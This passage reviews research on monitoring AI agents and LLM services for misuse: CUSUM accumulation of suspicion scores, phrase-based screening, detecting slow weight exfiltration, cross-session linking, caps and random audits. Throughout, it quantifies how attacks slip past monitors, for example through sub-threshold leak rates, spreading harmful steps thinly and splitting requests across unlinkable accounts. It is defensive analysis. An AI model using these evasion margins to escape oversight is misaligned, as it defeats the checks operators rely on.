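The monitor gives each event (a message, a tool's output or text attached to an action) a score between 0 and 1. This is the higher of a simple text classifier's score and a score from comparing the event with known attacks. An event that scores 0.50 or more raises an alarm on its own. The CUSUM subtracts a drift allowance from each score, equal to the median benign score of about 0.43, and keeps a running total. The highest total is the score for the whole trajectory. Corll kept the detector fixed, so the results isolate the effect of adding up the scores.

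The first experiment used 40 benign trajectories and nine with concentrated attacks, in which single events already scored high. The AUROC was 0.766 for single events and 0.858 for whole trajectories ranked by their CUSUM totals. The gain of 0.092 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 0.155.

The CUSUM accounts for only part of the improvement. Ranking trajectories by their highest single score gave 0.828, and the CUSUM's lead of 0.031 over that could be due to chance. This second comparison is fairer, because a per-event rule flags a trajectory exactly when its highest score crosses the threshold. The CUSUM also adds less when the detector is better. Its gain over single events was 0.137 with an earlier, weaker version of the detector.

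Corll then tested attacks spread over several events, in tasks where agents worked with shared code repositories. Each attack trajectory contained four harmful instructions, each scoring below 0.50. The trajectories Corll picked for the attacks already looked more suspicious than the benign ones before he inserted the instructions, so the fair measure was how much each CUSUM total rose. It rose by 0.143, 0.051, 0.033 and 0.008 in four attack trajectories. In six others, where Corll added harmless text instead, the median rise was 0.015.

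When each attack was paired with each harmless case, the attack had the larger rise in 17 of 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.708. The highest single score did not separate the two groups (AUROC 0.417), so the small effect came from accumulation. But if harmful and harmless text had the same effect, the attack would still have the larger rise in 17 or more pairs about 18% of the time. The two largest harmless rises also exceeded three of the four attack rises.

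The four trajectories came from only three tasks, so even counting four overstates the evidence. Running four models on those tasks would produce 12 trajectories, but trajectories from the same task share its structure and its ordinary level of suspicion. Corll calls counting them as independent "pseudo-replication". Corll looked for more tasks of the right kind but found none. With three tasks and six harmless cases, even a perfect separation between them would have a 1.2% probability of arising by chance.

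The same method failed on a broader set of actions, such as downloading files. The total did not rise for any of the three attack trajectories, and the AUROC was 0.167. The detector gave nearly every action, harmful or not, a score of about 0.42.

The CUSUM's arithmetic explains both results. With an allowance of 0.43, a step that scores 0.47 adds 0.04, so twenty of them add 0.8 although none reaches the alarm threshold of 0.50. A step that scores 0.42 subtracts 0.01, so any number of these leaves the total at zero. Lowering the allowance to 0.40 would make these steps raise the total, but benign steps that score 0.42 would raise it just as much. Corll tried allowances from 0.25 to 0.50 and found none that worked. At 0.25 the totals seemed to separate attacks from benign runs, with an AUROC of 0.889, but the detector was mostly detecting long tasks.

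A sum can therefore amplify a difference between harmful and benign scores, but it cannot create one.

### A formula for short conversations

A few months earlier, Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, had proposed a simpler rule for software that screens messages on their way to a language model. Such software often has no time to consult a second model, so it searches each message for suspicious phrases in several categories and gives the message a score. Averaging these scores works badly. A conversation in which every turn scores 0.5 has an average of 0.5, however long it goes on. Corll's formula instead adds up:

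- the highest score of any turn
- 0.45 times the fraction of turns that contain a suspicious phrase
- 0.15 for each category of phrase after the first
- fixed bonuses for steadily rising scores and for near-identical repeated messages

The software blocks a conversation when its score reaches 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 in the same category give a conversation score of 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, while one turn that scores 0.3 among three clean ones gives about 0.41.

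On 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and blocked 121 of 10,066 benign conversations (1.20%). Nearly all the attacks were synthetic, built from a collection of single-message attacks. On two other collections, where the attackers used innocent wording, the formula caught no attacks. A phrase list provides no information about such attacks to accumulate, unlike SafeDream, which reads the chatbot's internal activity.

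The synthetic attacks also affect the choice of settings. Raising the multiplier on the fraction of suspicious turns from 0.375 to 0.400 increased detection from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a group of attacks with the same phrase weight crossed 0.7 together. Real attacks would be less uniform. Corll describes tuning the settings on separate data, but the published tuning results have the same sample sizes and final rates as the main evaluation, so 90.8% may be optimistic.

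The formula would not work for an agent that runs for hundreds of steps. The amount it adds to the highest score depends on the fraction of suspicious turns rather than their number, so 28 suspicious steps in 1,000 add only 0.013. It can also block a benign agent during a long run, because one chance match with a score of 0.5, plus a match in each of two other categories at any point, gives at least 0.80, which is enough to block the agent. Accumulating evidence properly requires a total that falls on steps with nothing suspicious, as in a CUSUM.

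### A slow leak of model weights

Theft can also happen through a model's ordinary output. A compromised server could leak the model's weights, the numbers that define it, a little at a time through the model's choice of words. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, built an e-process to detect this.

The defender replays each prompt on a trusted server, using the same random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices), and notes every token that differs. Small numerical differences between runs also cause some mismatches, and between 41% and 87% of benign responses contained at least one, depending on the model. These harmless mismatches mostly occur where two tokens were nearly tied. The monitor therefore records, for each of seven cutoffs, whether the response contains a mismatch where the leading token was ahead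 by at least that much.

Each response counts as one observation per cutoff, so dependence between the tokens within it doesn't matter. For each cutoff, 125 benign responses give a cautious upper limit on how often such a mismatch normally occurs. The monitor bets that it will occur more often. If the limit is 10%, the largest permitted bet multiplies the evidence by 5.5 when the mismatch occurs and by 0.5 when it does not, which is fair at a rate of 10%. The monitor averages the seven e-processes and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is then at most 0.5%, and a further 0.5% covers the risk that the calibration responses were unrepresentative by chance.

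When the attacker could not predict the replay, the test raised an alarm in all 1,000 simulated streams for each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. It never raised a false alarm. An existing per-token rule, set to raise an alarm at the first "dangerous" token, missed all of these attacks and raised false alarms in at least 98% of benign streams.

An attacker who could predict the replay did much better. The table shows the share of streams that raised an alarm within 250 responses, at three leak rates in bits per token:

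| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The last two models had more harmless mismatches at places that were not close ties, so their benign limits were higher and the leak stayed below them. Waiting longer does not help, because the monitor bets only when the observed rate exceeds the limit. A leak below the limit can continue indefinitely, and the amount leaked grows in proportion to time rather than to the square root of time.

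A larger calibration set would help. With 125 responses, the monitor must allow a rate of 5.6% even for a mismatch that never occurred during calibration. Lowering that rate to 1% would take about 720 responses.

The 1,000 streams resample the same 250 test responses, so they are weak evidence about new prompts or hardware. The leak also began with the first response. The monitor sets its bets by the average rate so far, which reacts slowly after a long clean period. Suppose the limit is 10%, the benign rate is 5%, and a leak raises it to 50% after 1,000 clean responses. The average then takes another 125 responses to reach 10%, and the monitor places no bets before that. As with the SPRT, restarting the evidence at regular intervals would shorten this delay.

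### More informative scores

A defender can counter the square-root limit by making each harmful step easier to detect. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts and found that detection can depend heavily on what the monitor judges. In some attacks, a user split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and in others, a tool's output contained planted instructions. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had AUROCs of 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on planted instructions. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on planted instructions, barely better than chance.

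Those figures describe whole transcripts, and single steps are harder to judge. Suppose a monitor's scores for benign and harmful steps each followed a bell curve, with an AUROC of 0.95. At a threshold that flags 2% of benign steps, it would flag about 61% of harmful ones, and the limit would be about 23 harmful steps in 1,000. With an AUROC of 0.52, it would flag only 2.4% of harmful steps, and all 1,000 steps could be harmful without producing enough evidence for an alarm.

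Monitors that were good at ranking still timed their alarms poorly. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first alarm fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the attacker's goal. An earlier alarm interrupts legitimate work, and a later one comes too late to prevent the harm. The interval had a median length of ten messages, but every monitor did poorly when the harmful task was split up.

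Scores may also become less informative over time. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Weaker visible signals mean less evidence per step.

### Linking sessions and accounts

If an attacker splits 100,000 steps among a hundred accounts that the defender cannot connect, the defender is in effect testing a hundred separate trajectories, and the limit rises from about 280 harmful steps to 2,800. If the defender links the wrong accounts and merges an attacker's record with nine innocent ones of the same length, the evidence falls to a tenth, and any alarm also implicates nine innocent people.

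*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes the basic form of this defence. The service keeps a buffer of each account's past queries and responses, and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse.

The defender still needs a good way to read the combined record. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested three approaches with the same underlying model. One judged each session alone, one read every message from all the sessions at once, and one read only the 50 messages that a ranking program had picked out as most significant. There were 26 attacks, each in an ordinary version and in a harder one tuned against the single-session judge. There were also 14 routine benign cases and 14 that resembled attacks:

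| What the model read | Ordinary attacks caught | Harder attacks caught | False alarms, routine | False alarms, lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| All messages at once | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

Reading the full record at once caught slightly fewer attacks than judging each session alone, but it also raised fewer false alarms. In six of the harder attacks, the model flagged at least one session when judging it alone but did not flag the full record. The longest record filled only 15% of the model's context window, so every record fit in full. The many ordinary messages diluted the few suspicious ones, much as averaging does. The experiment was small, and all the readers used one family of models.

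It also shows how many tokens linking takes. A full record averaged about 51,000 tokens, and the attack records had about 24 sessions each. Rereading everything after each new session would take roughly twelve times as many tokens as reading the record once at the end.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a list of the attack components each user has obtained across sessions, instead of a selection of messages. Experts first break each type of attack into the components it requires. After every session, a language model reads the agent's outputs and adds any components it finds to the user's list. *Magnet* flags the user once the list covers a set fraction of the components for any type of attack. The method ignores the user's stated purpose, which is easy to disguise.

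They tested it on 336 scenarios, half of them attacks. The benign half mixed real chatbot conversations with failed attack attempts. Their published rates imply these counts:

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 168 | Recall | False alarms, of 168 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 | 44.6% | 3 | 61.0% |
| 20 selected messages | 121 | 72.0% | 7 | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 75.0% | 6 | 84.0% |

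F1 is an average of recall and precision, where precision is the share of alarms that are real. Linking sessions made a large difference. Magnet's lead over the selected messages was five attacks, which could be due to chance.

Magnet lost less recall than the detector using selected messages in a separate test on 100 attacks, where repeated copies of one session filled the history. With 25 copies, Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, while the other detector's fell from 59% to 43% because duplicates crowded out other evidence. Magnet counts each component once, however often it appears, and benign sessions never remove it, so adding legitimate work doesn't help an attacker hide.

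The same property puts busy legitimate users at risk. Suppose an attack has five components, and each benign session has a 1% chance of appearing to produce any given one. After 100 sessions, about 10% of benign users have a complete set, and after 300 sessions about 78% do. Letting old entries expire would prevent this but would also help a patient attacker. Isak and Dressman tested only two types of harm, phishing and an incendiary weapon, and assumed an attacker who stays on one account and does not adapt. The method detects only attacks that an expert has broken down into components in advance.

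Linking has a firmer limit when innocent users also make each of the requests. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who collect permissible answers through accounts that the service cannot connect, then combine them elsewhere. The service receives the same requests whether the answers go to one person or to several strangers, so even a better classifier cannot distinguish the two cases. They proved that if the attacker can also retry, no rule based only on the requests can rarely refuse innocent users and still stop the attacks.

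The authors tested ten policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 benign requests for the same functions. The policies could refuse at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. The authors conclude that defenders need more than the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers. They note that stronger identity checks reduce access and privacy. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or network address, which means collecting more data about every user to catch a few attackers.

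### Caps on what one trajectory may do

A cap on an action limits harm even if the monitor detects nothing. If a task allows at most ten messages to outside addresses, an attacker can send no more than ten harmful ones in that trajectory. A cap of 50 would add little protection, because 50 harmful steps in 1,000 already give the example monitor about three times the evidence it needs.

The cap has to cover all of an attacker's trajectories together. A hundred trajectories with ten messages each allow 1,000 harmful messages, far more than the 280 harmful steps that a single test linked across them would allow. Capping only the length of each trajectory can even let an attacker take more harmful steps. The limit is 28 harmful steps in one trajectory of 1,000 steps but about 20 in a trajectory of 500, so an attacker who runs two of the shorter trajectories with separate tests can take about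 40.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that the defender can limit the channel in the weight leak but not close it, because a server has to return text to its users. At the fastest undetected rate in their table for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.030 bits per token, a cap of one million tokens a day would let out about 3.8 kilobytes daily. Copying 30 billion weights at 16 bits each would then take more than 40,000 years. A 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 responses of the length in the experiment. A cap is therefore useful against bulk theft, but small secrets have to be kept away from the server.

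### Random audits

Audits can find harmful steps that the monitor scores as normal. The operator picks steps at random, regardless of score, and has a stronger model or a person examine each one closely. Suppose 28 of 1,000 steps are harmful, the operator audits 5% of all steps, and the auditor recognises 90% of the harmful ones it examines. The chance of catching a given harmful step is 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%. The chance of catching at least one of the 28 is 1 − 0.955²⁸, or about 72%.

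This probability depends on the number of harmful steps and not on the length of the trajectory. At 5%, the chance is one half for 15 harmful steps and 95% for 65, whether they lie among 1,000 steps or 100,000. The attacker can no longer hide more harm by adding legitimate work, so the square-root limit gives way to a constant. But the number of audits grows with the length, and a fixed budget loses its effect:

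| Steps | Harmful steps at the square-root limit | Caught with 5% audited | Caught with 50 audits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 | 72% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 88 | 98% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 280 | over 99.9% | 12% |

Against an attacker at the square-root limit, the number of audits needs to grow only with the square root of the run's length. About 500 audits in 100,000 steps keep the chance of catching the attack at 72%.

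The assumption of 90% recognition is demanding. If the auditor recognised only 13.6% of harmful steps, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands, the chance of catching at least one of the 28 would be 17%. Recognition could be close to zero for steps that look harmful only in combination, so the auditor may also need to read the surrounding steps, which takes more work. An auditor who wrongly condemns one benign step in 1,000 would also raise a false alarm on about 5% of benign trajectories with 50 audits each.

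Audits are also slow. If the attack continues, the first harmful step an auditor catches is, on average, the 22nd. Audits must be cheap as well. In the earlier cost example, harm costs an average of $4 per trajectory without monitoring. Catching 72% of attacks could save at most $2.90 of that, or about six cents for each of the 50 audits. At that price the auditor has to be a model, except on tasks where the stakes or the chance of an attack are much higher.

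The operator can get more from the same 50 audits by first examining every step that the monitor flags. The monitor that flags 2% of benign steps and 50% of harmful ones raises about 33 flags on a trajectory with 28 harmful steps. The auditor then has a 45% chance of discovering each harmful step and is almost certain to find at least one. The operator can use the remaining audits on random unflagged steps, which helps if the attacker uses a kind of harmful step that the monitor flags no more often than chance. In the worst case, where the monitor never flags the harmful steps, about 19 of the 50 audits go to benign flags, and the other 31 have about a 55% chance of catching at least one of the 28 harmful steps.
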